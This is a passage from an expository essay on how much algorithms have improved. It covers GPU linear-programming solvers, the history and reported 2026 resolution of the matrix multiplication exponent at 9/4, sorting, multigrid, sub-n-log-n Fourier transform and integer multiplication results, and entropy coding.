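The CPU times in the same table show that, without a GPU, PDHG improves on Gurobi for some huge problems and does worse on others. PDLP was about nine times faster than Gurobi on TSP-Gaia-10M and three and a half times faster on Design Match, but it was almost eight times slower on Supply Chain and failed on Production Inventory, which Gurobi solved. These comparisons don't account for PDHG's lower accuracy.

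The amount of algorithmic progress depends on the hardware used for the comparison. Switching from simplex to PDHG gives mixed results on a CPU but a very large gain on a GPU for huge problems, because simplex can barely use the GPU. This gain comes from combining the algorithm with the hardware, so dividing it between software and hardware would be arbitrary. The satisfiability solvers showed a milder version of this effect, since the newer ones gained far more from a modern computer than the older ones did.

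Hardware and algorithms do not always reinforce each other in this way. Koch and colleagues observe that better MIP algorithms mostly reduce the number of subproblems, while extra processor cores mostly help by solving more of them at once. In their tests, the old solvers solved two of the 339 MIPs without branching and the new ones solved 25, which left less work to divide among the cores.

The slow progress in linear programming after 2004 was thus partly due to the limits of the algorithms that suited CPUs. A new type of processor made a different algorithm competitive and created room for improvement that tests on CPUs could not have revealed. How much room remains is unknown. A solver must read every nonzero number in the problem at least once, which sets a simple lower bound on its work. Each round of PDHG reads them about twice, and a hard problem can take many thousands of rounds.

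## The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematicians now know the exact limit on how slowly the running time of matrix multiplication can grow with matrix size, whereas nobody knows how much faster linear programming could become. OpenAI proved the matrix multiplication limit in November 2026, 57 years after the first improvement on the schoolbook method. This makes it possible to check how close each earlier record came, and whether the tiny gains after 1990 were a sign that little room remained.

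The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes each of the n² entries in the answer from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. That takes n multiplications per entry, or n³ in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the smallest number such that, for any ε > 0, some method needs at most a constant times n^(ω+ε) arithmetic operations. The definition includes ε because there may be no single best method, only a series of methods whose exponents approach ω. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω is at least 2 because any method must produce n² entries.

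### Strassen's seven multiplications

Take two matrices with two rows each. The first has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications to find the four entries of the answer, which are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
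- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅, and the bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, m₃ + m₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, as required.

The method saves one multiplication in eight but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This trade is worthwhile for large enough matrices because the letters can also stand for blocks of a matrix. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program can cut each into four blocks, use the identity to reduce the task to seven products of 512 × 512 blocks, then repeat the process on each product. Ten rounds leave 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications of single numbers, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. In general, the program can halve an n × n matrix log₂ n times, so it does 7^(log₂ n) multiplications, which equals n^(log₂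 7), or about n^2.81. The number of additions grows no faster.

By the same reasoning, if an identity multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications, then ω is at most log r / log v. A single finite formula can therefore lower the exponent for matrices of every size.

### The records up to August 2026

The table lists the main records. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) recounts much of the history up to 2014, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two figures. The final column shows roughly how much faster each method is than the one in the row above for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors. The method in the first row is compared with the schoolbook method.

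| Year | Researchers | Exponent | Speed-up for a million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 14-fold |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 1.5-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 35-fold |
| 1987 | Strassen | 2.479 | 1.8-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 4.2-fold |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3730 | 3.5% |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728642 | 0.2% |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.0004% |
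| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.006% |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.3% |
| 2026 | August record, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.2% |

Between 1969 and 1990, matrix multiplication methods became about 390 times faster for matrices with a million rows, or about 33 percent faster a year, which is close to Sherry and Thompson's figure for hardware. Over the next 36 years, they became 6 percent faster in total.

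*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports the August record, which came from a better program for solving an optimisation problem that Alman and colleagues had already set up. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve helped build the program, and the record did not need a new mathematical idea. Researchers are now working on the fourth decimal place of the exponent, which makes the field look very much like one that has almost reached its limit.

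### How the laser method works

Every record from 1987 to August 2026 used some form of Strassen's laser method. The method builds on Arnold Schönhage's discovery that computing several unrelated matrix products together can take fewer operations than computing them separately.

Multiplying a column of four numbers by a row of four numbers gives a four-by-four table and takes 16 multiplications. Multiplying two unrelated lists of nine numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes nine. Schönhage found a way to do both jobs with 17 multiplications instead of 25. The answer contains a small error, but Dario Bini had shown how to remove such errors without affecting the exponent.

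Schönhage also proved a rule for turning savings of this kind into a bound on ω. The size of a matrix product is the number of multiplications the schoolbook method uses to compute it. If a batch of unrelated products can be computed with r multiplications, then the sum of their sizes, each raised to the power ω/3, is at most r. Here the sizes are 16 and 9 and r is 17, so 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which implies that ω is below 2.55. Strassen's identity is the case of a single product of size 8 computed with 7 multiplications, which gives 8^(ω/3) ≤ 7.

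The rule only works if the products have no variables in common. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had a much cheaper batch whose products overlap. In one version it contains six small products with a total size of 21, and it takes only eight multiplications. Applying Schönhage's rule directly would put ω below 1, which is impossible. The laser method gets rid of the overlap first:

1. Start with a cheap batch of overlapping products.
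2. Replace every number in it with a block, apply the batch again inside each block, and repeat this many times. After N rounds there are 6ᴺ products, which together take 8ᴺ multiplications.
3. Set some of the variables to zero, which removes every product that uses them. Choose these variables so that the remaining products have nothing in common.
4. Apply Schönhage's rule to the products that remain.

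The third step wastes work because it discards products that the algorithm has already computed. Even so, Coppersmith and Winograd reached an exponent of 2.3872 this way. They then squared their batch before applying the method, which gave 36 products, and merged these into 15 larger ones. Merged products no longer have to be separated from each other, so less work was wasted and the exponent fell to 2.3755.

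The third power brought no improvement, and the calculations for higher powers were too complicated to do by hand. Two decades later, Andrew Stothers used a computer to analyse the fourth power. Virginia Vassilevska Williams then analysed the eighth, and François Le Gall the 16th and 32nd. Going from the 16th power to the 32nd changed the bound on the exponent only in the seventh decimal place.

### What the barriers ruled out

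In 2014, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved limits on the method that explain why the gains had become so small. Analysing ever higher powers of the batch in the same way could not bring the exponent down to 2.3725, which was less than 0.0004 below Le Gall's record. A much wider class of methods that can merge the products more freely could not reach 2.3078.

Researchers got around the narrower barrier in less than a decade. Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou noticed that the usual analysis lost something because it treated the three sets of variables alike in choosing which ones to set to zero. They made the choice asymmetric and lowered the bound to 2.371866. They still started from Coppersmith and Winograd's batch, but the barrier did not cover their new analysis. Researchers had not come close to testing the wider barrier by August 2026, when they had covered less than 3 percent of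 the distance from Le Gall's record to 2.3078.

Maier suggests that a true exponent of 9/4 would explain why decades of methods stalled near 2.37. The barriers seem a better explanation. Even if the exponent is 9/4, the laser method stalled 0.12 above it, and it would have stalled in the same place if the exponent were 2.

### From polynomials to 9/4

In late September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that ω is below 2.258. A preprint dated 2 October lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published the result on 6 October in a release of 722 AI-written manuscripts, according to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026).

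The new proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials, such as 3 + 2z + 5z². If two polynomials have 100 coefficients each, the schoolbook method multiplies every coefficient of one by every coefficient of the other, which takes 10,000 multiplications. But their product has only 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points determine all of them. A program can evaluate both polynomials at 199 points, multiply the two values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results. Evaluation and reconstruction use only additions and multiplications by fixed constants, which don't affect the exponent, so only the 199 multiplications of one value by another count.

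Pass gives a version of the argument that shows where 9/4 comes from. Suppose a program must multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P₁₁. It first forms the ten combinations P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, P₁₀ − zP₁₁ and multiplies each by A. It then shifts the second result by one place, the third by two places and so on, and adds them all up. Most terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z¹⁰AP₁₁. If the polynomials are short, these two terms don't overlap, so the program can read off AP₁. Subtracting this from the first of the ten results gives AP₂, which then gives AP₃, and so on.

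Ten multiplications have now produced 11 products, but each combination is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the gain. The program can fit part of a further product into the gap between the two remaining pieces by adding one small extra term to each combination, without making any of them longer. Ten multiplications then achieve what would otherwise take 12.

With c multiplications instead of ten, the number of products rises by a factor of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats the trick in many variables, applying it in turn to the rows, the columns and the inner dimension of the matrices. This gives a method for every exponent above

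(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is below the record of August 2026. It gives 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4.

OpenAI's proof also contains a more efficient way to separate products that share variables. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) apply this method, without any polynomials, to the batch that Strassen used in 1987. The batch is two products of size n that share one set of variables and together take n + 1 multiplications. Under the new rule, the pair counts as a single product of size 2n, so (2n)^(ω/3) ≤ n + 1. For n = 3 this is 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, which puts ω below 2.3212. Strassen's analysis of the same family gave 2.479. Researchers could therefore have used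 a batch known for almost 40 years to beat every record based on Coppersmith and Winograd's, if they had found a better way to separate its products.

### Human proofs and extensions

The original proof showed that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it didn't construct one. By the end of October, Pass and Shpilka had each given explicit algorithms. OpenAI had stated the result only for complex numbers. Several researchers extended it to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends it to formulas with integer coefficients. Doğan and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

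Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) studied matrices that are not square. Their paper, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, builds on work by Przemysław Uznański to show that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes about n² steps. The exponent for this shape cannot go lower, because the answer has n² entries. When n is a million, the shared dimension can be 1,000, while the laser method had reached this exponent only for a shared dimension of up to about 85.

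Amanov and colleagues also proved a barrier for the new technique. No combination of the ingredients of their proof can bring the exponent for square matrices below 9/4. In October this barrier looked much like those of 2014, and someone who believed that ω was 2 could have taken it as a reason to look for another technique.

### The proof that 9/4 is the limit

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no technique can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's of about 2.5n², had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least a few times n², which allowed ω to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) found the existence of a lower bound even more surprising than its value. He had not expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof that P differs from NP.

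The argument, as Maier explains, is by contradiction. It concerns networks of small tables, joined by shared indices, that test whether all the words in a list are different. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress these networks repeatedly. But a separate lower bound shows that the networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method can exist.

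The preprint also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with a million rows, this is about 16 trillion, compared with 2.5 trillion from Bläser's bound. The preprint's bound is weak for small matrices, giving a minimum of only three multiplications for two-by-two matrices, where the true minimum is seven.

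The result, like the lower bound for sorting, depends on the model of computation. In this model, a program is a fixed list of arithmetic operations on the entries of the matrices, and its output must equal the correct answer as an algebraic identity. The bound therefore doesn't apply to programs that work with the individual bits of the entries or that give only approximate answers.

OpenAI's Lean formalization covers ω = 9/4 over every field for programs that only add, subtract and multiply. It leaves out the bound for particular sizes and also division, which the preprint's theorem allows. Strassen showed in 1973, however, that over infinite fields one can eliminate division without changing the exponent. The website Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, reports that it rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and that two separate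 checking programs accepted it.

### Small gains far from the limit

Between 1990 and August 2026, the record upper bound on the exponent fell from 2.3755 to 2.371177. This closed about 3 percent of the 0.1255 gap between the 1990 record and the true value, 9/4. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constants, those 36 years of work reduced the number of operations by about 6 percent. The step from 2.371177 to 9/4 reduced it by a further factor of about 5.

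The shrinking gains therefore did not mean that the limit was near. In September 2026, an observer judging from the recent records would have estimated the remaining room for improvement at a few percent at most. The 2014 barrier results were a better guide, because they showed that the standard analysis would produce only tiny gains whether or not a better technique existed.

Researchers who ignored the slowdown and trusted the conjecture that the exponent is 2 were also wrong. If it had been 2, methods for multiplying matrices with a million rows could still have become about 170 times faster, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in the conjecture over the decades, but he was sceptical because nobody had a strong argument for it. People believed it largely because 2 is a simple number and no proof had ruled it out.

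The barriers of 2014 lay well above the true exponent, whereas the one from October 2026 equaled it. The October barrier covered only one set of ingredients, so it took a lower bound on the problem itself to show that they were equal.

### Why practical code is unaffected

Strassen's identity is simple enough to use, but for small matrices its extra additions outweigh the multiplications it saves. The schoolbook method takes 2n³ − n² additions and multiplications in total. Using the identity once and the schoolbook method for the seven smaller products takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n², which is fewer only when n is above 15. On real computers the break-even point is usually much higher, because the additions require moving a lot of data and modern processors are built to do schoolbook multiplication quickly.

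The methods with exponents near 9/4 are entirely impractical. Pass describes the explicit version as "galactic", with enormous hidden constants. If its constant were a billion times that of Strassen's method, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 10¹⁶ rows. Such a matrix would have 10³² entries, far more than all the world's computers could store.

The lower bound doesn't show that existing code is close to optimal either. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the bound is about 3 million multiplications, while Strassen's method uses 282 million when applied recursively down to single numbers. AI systems such as AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve have searched for better identities for small matrices. Such identities could narrow this gap without changing ω, but nobody knows how much of it an algorithm could close.

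## Fourier transforms, integer multiplication, sorting and multigrid

By 2019, researchers had algorithms with growth rates they thought could not be improved for four standard problems: sorting a list, solving the grid equations of physics, computing a Fourier transform and multiplying long whole numbers. They had proved this for sorting and grid equations, but it was mostly a belief for the other two. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released algorithms for Fourier transforms and integer multiplication whose running times grow more slowly than n log n.

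| Problem | Growth rate reached | When | Evidence that it was the best possible | Growth rate in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparison | n log n | 1945 | Proof | n log n |
| Grid equations (multigrid) | n | 1960s | Proof | n |
| Fourier transform | n log n | 1965 | Proof for restricted circuits only | about n√(log n) |
| Integer multiplication | n log n | 2019 | Conjecture | slightly below n log n |

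### Sorting by comparison

The counting argument showing that three items need three comparisons extends to lists of any length. A list of n items has n! = 1 × 2 × … × n possible orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so the worst case takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than 2.5 percent.

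However, comparisons are only part of the running time. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, then sorts each side the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes about 24.8 million comparisons on average, a third more than the minimum. It is still often faster than merge sort on numbers because it rearranges them in place instead of copying them to a second list.

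Programmers have found several ways to speed up sorting since then. Many real lists are partly sorted, so Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, looks for stretches that are already in order and merges them. If a list of a million items is already sorted, Timsort needs only 999,999 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the hardest lists.

Other gains come from adapting algorithms to the way processors work. A processor predicts the result of a comparison and starts on the next instructions before the comparison finishes. If the prediction is wrong, it has to discard that work, and quicksort causes many wrong predictions on random data. BlockQuicksort, which Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiss published in 2016, compares a block of 128 items with the pivot, records the results, and then moves the items, so the processor doesn't have to predict the result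 of each comparison. In their tests, it sorted over 80 percent more random integers per second than the standard C++ routine in the GCC compiler.

Jan Wassenberg and colleagues went further in 2022 with vqsort, which compares several numbers with the pivot in a single instruction. They measured it at up to 20 times the speed of standard library routines. Some of this gain comes from hardware, since older processors lack such instructions. The AI system AlphaDev found shorter routines even for sorting very short lists. These improvements all came after the growth rate had reached its proven limit.

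### Sorting without comparisons

Radix sort avoids the lower bound. To sort a million 32-bit numbers, a program can treat each as four digits, each with 256 possible values. It counts how many numbers have each value of the last digit, uses those counts to work out where each group belongs, and moves every number to its place. It then does the same for the other three digits, keeping ties in their existing order. After four passes the list is sorted, and the program has not compared any two numbers. Using a digit as an address gives each step 256 possible outcomes instead of two, so the counting argument does not apply.

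Sorting n integers of a fixed length takes time proportional to n. Longer integers need more passes over the data, but in 2002 Yijie Han and Mikkel Thorup found a randomised method that takes about n√(log log n) steps for integers of any length that fits in one machine word.

Lower bounds outside the comparison model are much harder to prove. OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication includes a superlinear lower bound for tensor networks that test whether a list contains duplicates, and *Go Check Yourself* derived a conditional version for ordinary Boolean circuits. Sorting puts duplicates next to each other, so a similar bound should apply to circuits that sort. Nobody has yet worked out how far the bound exceeds linear growth.

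### Multigrid

Suppose an engineer knows the temperature along the edges of a metal plate and wants the steady temperature everywhere inside. The engineer would usually cover the plate with a grid and require the temperature at each interior point to equal the average of its four neighbours. This gives one equation and one unknown for each interior point.

The simplest way to solve the equations is to guess all the temperatures and repeatedly move each one towards the average of its neighbours. This removes jagged errors quickly and smooth errors very slowly. On a rod divided into 100 intervals, one sweep of a standard version cuts the most jagged errors to a third or less, but halving the smoothest error takes about 2,100 sweeps.

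Multigrid, which Radii Fedorenko introduced in the early 1960s, uses coarser grids to deal with the smooth errors:

1. Do a few sweeps on the full grid, until the remaining error is smooth.
2. Copy the equations for that error to a grid with twice the spacing, where the same error looks more jagged.
3. Repeat these steps on coarser and coarser grids, until there are few enough points to solve the equations directly.
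4. Return through the finer grids, using each coarse answer to correct the next finer one and doing a few more sweeps.

Each coarser grid on the plate has a quarter as many points as the one before, so one round takes at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, times the work on the full grid. Each round reduces the error by a factor that hardly depends on grid size, so the total work is proportional to the number of unknowns, n. No method can have a lower growth rate, because every method has to write down n temperatures.

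For a cube with 64 points along each side, an older elimination method that skips most of the zeros takes about 64⁷ steps, while multigrid takes about 64³. Ignoring constants, reaching this limit cut the number of steps by a factor of about 17 million.

Later work aimed partly to reduce the constant factors. Achi Brandt, who developed multigrid into a practical method in the 1970s, set the goal of solving a problem with no more than about ten times the work of writing down its equations. Multigrid can meet this goal on simple problems but not on many harder ones. If the plate conducts heat far better in one direction than in the other, for example, ordinary sweeps smooth the error in only one direction, and a coarser grid can't represent what remains. One remedy is to update a whole line of points at once. Another is algebraic multigrid, developed in the 1980s, which builds the coarser levels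 from the coefficients of the equations and so also works without a regular grid.

Parallel computers created a new difficulty for multigrid, because the coarse grids have too few points to keep every processor busy. Suppose 4,096 processors share a cubic grid with 1,024 points along each side, or 262,144 points per processor. After six coarsenings each processor has a single point, and on the next grid most are idle. Messages between processors can then take longer than the arithmetic. Developers have responded by gathering the coarse grids onto fewer processors and by choosing sweeps that can update many points at once, even if these need slightly more arithmetic.

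Engineers can also make progress by reducing the number of unknowns, which the limit on work per unknown does not rule out. With a basic method, halving the grid spacing cuts the approximation error to a quarter. To make the error 100 times smaller in three dimensions, an engineer needs ten times as many points in each direction, or 1,000 times as many in all. A fourth-order method, whose error falls to a sixteenth when the spacing halves, needs only about 32 times as many points in all if the temperature varies smoothly.

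### Counting the operations in a Fourier transform

A discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound, and computes how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each result is a weighted sum of all the samples, so calculating the results one by one takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the results in pairs. For each pair, it multiplies one number by a constant, then adds and subtracts the two numbers to get two of the final results. Each half can be split in the same way, which gives log₂ n levels.

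The numbers are complex, so each has a real and an imaginary part. For each pair of numbers, the one multiplication takes six real-number operations and the two additions take four, for a total of ten. With n/2 pairs at each of log₂ n levels, the full transform takes about 5n log₂ n operations.

In 1968 R. Yavne reduced this to about 4n log₂ n. The method, now known as split-radix, divides the samples into one half and two quarters, which makes more of the constants trivial to multiply by. Yavne's record stood for about 36 years, until James Van Buskirk broke it with the help of a program that generates FFT code. Johnson and Frigo, in *A modified split-radix FFT with reduced arithmetic complexity*, matched Van Buskirk's count of 34/9 n log₂ n, about 6 percent below Yavne's. They made a simple change to split-radix, rescaling the constants so that the real or imaginary part of many of them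 became 1 or −1, which saves a multiplication. In 2023 Alman and Rao, in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, lowered the coefficient from 34/9 (about 3.78) to 3.75. For about a million samples, improvements since 1965 have reduced the count from 105 million operations to 79 million.

Organising the same calculation better brings a far larger gain. A highly optimised FFT program runs 5 to 40 times faster than a typical textbook version, and the ratio grows with the number of samples. Much of the difference comes from how the programs use memory. LibreTexts' *Review of the Cooley Tukey FFT* explains that a textbook program may work breadth-first, finishing all the pairs at one level before starting the next. A depth-first program finishes one part of the transform before starting another.

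Suppose the samples take up 16 megabytes and the processor has one megabyte of fast memory. A breadth-first program reads all the data from slow memory 20 times, once per level. A depth-first program soon reaches parts small enough to fit in fast memory, so it reads the data from slow memory only about five times. Both do the same arithmetic, so an operation count would show no progress.

### Below n log n for the Fourier transform

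Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that computing the Fourier transform of n numbers takes at least (n/2) log₂ n steps if the program never multiplies by a constant larger than one. His proof uses the determinant, which measures how much a transformation stretches volume and is n^(n/2) for the Fourier transform. Each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers and can at most double the largest determinant available so far, so reaching n^(n/2) takes at least that many steps. The ordinary FFT takes n log₂ n such steps, twice this lower bound.

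Multiplying by a large constant can increase the determinant much faster, so the proof fails without the restriction. Later lower bounds by Christos Papadimitriou and Nir Ailon also relied on restrictions, according to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026). Nobody had either proved that unrestricted methods need n log n steps or found a faster one.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a Fourier transform algorithm with running time n(log n)^(1−δ), where δ = 10⁻¹³. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) described it as faster than the FFT "in some VERY theoretical sense". Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an improvement to δ = 0.00102 by 11 October, with a proof checked in Lean. At a million samples, this δ reduces the running time by about 0.3 percent relative to n log n, ignoring constant factors.

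On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of log n in the number of steps needed for a Fourier transform is one half. A transform of any length n needs at least a constant times n√(log n) steps, and n(log n)^(1/2+ε) steps are enough for any ε > 0. These bounds apply to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values and the weights can be arbitrarily large. OpenAI formalised both bounds in Lean, and a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof within a day.

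Maier outlines OpenAI's arguments for the faster method and the lower bound. The faster method starts with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions. If a circuit processes many inputs together with suitably shifted signs, a low-degree polynomial gives almost all of the results exactly, and the circuit corrects the rest separately. For the lower bound, OpenAI shows that if a circuit were too small, the Fourier transform could be written as a highly repetitive table of numbers plus a few corrections, which a separate argument rules out.

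For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the gain could be at most four- or fivefold, ignoring constant factors. Morgenstern's theorem implies that any circuit with fewer than (n/2) log₂ n steps must use constants larger than one, which can magnify rounding errors. The model also doesn't count data movement, which takes the most time in real programs. The old limit was wrong for circuits in general but still holds for those with small constants, which are closer to the programs people use.

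### Integer multiplication from Karatsuba to n log n

The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. According to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026), mathematicians had believed for millennia that no method was faster. Andrey Kolmogorov presented this as a conjecture at a Moscow seminar in 1960, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, disproved it within about a week.

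To multiply 47 by 82, Karatsuba's method computes 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 2 = 14 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 2) = 110. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 64, so the answer is 3,200 + 640 + 14 = 3,854. This takes three multiplications instead of four. As with Strassen's method for matrices, the digits can stand for longer blocks, which reduces the growth rate to about n^1.585. The blogger Henry (2025) estimates that the method becomes worthwhile for numbers of roughly 100 digits.

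Faster methods of multiplying integers use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) gives the example of 1,234 times 5,678, which has seven column totals: 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying turns these into 7,006,652. For long numbers, the program finds the totals by transforming both lists of digits, multiplying the results point by point and reversing the transform.

Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used this idea in 1971 to reach n log n log log n, and conjectured that the true growth rate was n log n (UNSW 2019). In 2007 Martin Fürer replaced log log n with K^(log* n) for some constant K, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any n up to 2^65536. Later work reduced K to 4, and Harvey and van der Hoeven then removed the extra factor in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

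These improvements were far too small to matter in practice. If the hidden constants were equal, the version with K = 4 would beat Schönhage and Strassen's only for numbers with more than 2^(2^4096) digits. According to Henry, the n log n method becomes useful only at sizes above 2^(1729^12), a number with more than 10³⁸ digits. The widely used GMP library still uses Schönhage and Strassen's method for its longest numbers.

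The new algorithm confirmed only half of the 48-year-old conjecture, although UNSW announced it in 2019 as a confirmation of the conjecture. Harvey and van der Hoeven had shown that n log n was attainable, but the best unconditional lower bound for general circuits was still proportional to n. The strongest evidence for the other half was a 2019 proof by Peyman Afshani and colleagues that Boolean circuits for multiplication need about n log n gates if a conjecture about communication networks is true. According to that conjecture, relay stations in a two-way network can't increase its capacity by mixing messages.

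The number of steps also depends on the machine model. Harvey and van der Hoeven count steps on a multitape Turing machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on each of several tapes. Schönhage had shown by 1980 that a machine able to follow pointers through its memory can multiply in a number of steps proportional to n.

### Below n log n for multiplication

OpenAI's October release included a multiplication algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε equal to 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. It works on multitape Turing machines and in Boolean circuits, so it would also refute the conjecture about networks. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts had widely believed this result to be false, whereas most of the other surprising results in the release were thought to be true.

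The algorithm transforms lists whose length is a product of different prime numbers. Vitalik explains that such a list can be arranged as a grid with one dimension per prime, and the transforms along all the dimensions carried out at once. The work then reduces to many Walsh transforms, each of which combines 2ᵏ numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube, one direction at a time. Two cubes normally need 2k rounds of combining. If they could exchange contents partway through without extra work, 2k − 2 rounds would be enough, but making them compatible for the exchange takes two rounds, which cancels the saving. With a very large batch of cubes, OpenAI's method keeps a tiny part of the saving.

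With the original ε, saving even 1 percent would require a number so long that the logarithm of its length had about 10⁵² digits, assuming equal constant factors. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous. Fürer's advance in 2007 saved less than a factor of log log n, and the later ones saved much less, whereas a saving of any fixed power of log n eventually exceeds all of them. From 1971 to 2019, the improvements had shrunk as the record approached n log n, as one would expect near a true limit.

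Harvey knew of no Lean proof of this result on 20 October, whereas the Fourier result had one. Harvey had not checked most of the details but found the argument plausible after studying it for two weeks with an AI model's help. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some unformalised results in the release "could have issues". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the whole release and repaired 14 others.

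Other people quickly improved the exponent. By 12 October, Big O Speedrun listed a claimed ε of 0.0016, about 10⁵² times the original, and a slightly smaller value that people had checked. The GitHub user 1337isnot1337 later reached 0.003 in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, assuming that OpenAI's underlying construction is correct. For numbers with a million binary digits, 0.003 would save just under 1 percent if the constants were equal, but they are not, and Vitalik describes the algorithm as galactic.

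## Lossless compression and the Hutter Prize

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a program can restore every byte. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no method can go below a certain average size, called the entropy. This limit is proven, unlike the n log n limit that researchers had conjectured for Fourier transforms and integer multiplication. But nobody can calculate it for real text, so the field measures progress by the smallest size anyone has reached on a fixed file. The Hutter Prize has kept such records since 2006.

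### Entropy and arithmetic coding

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code uses two bits per letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 reduces the average to 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Shannon's theorem shows that no lossless code can average fewer bits per letter than the entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the letters, where p is a letter's probability. The entropy of this source is exactly 1.75 bits, so the code's average length cannot be reduced.

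Most probabilities are less convenient. A letter with a probability of 0.9 should take only 0.15 bits, but no code word is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by turning the whole message into a single number. It divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so that A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, C gets 0.75 to 0.875 and D gets the rest. To encode BAC, the program narrows the range to B's part, 0.5 to 0.75. It divides that part in the same proportions and takes A's share, 0.5 to 0.625, then C's share of that, 0.59375 to 0.609375. The final range is 1/64 wide, and the six binary digits 100110 identify it. Six bits is the ideal length for B (two), A (one) and C (three).

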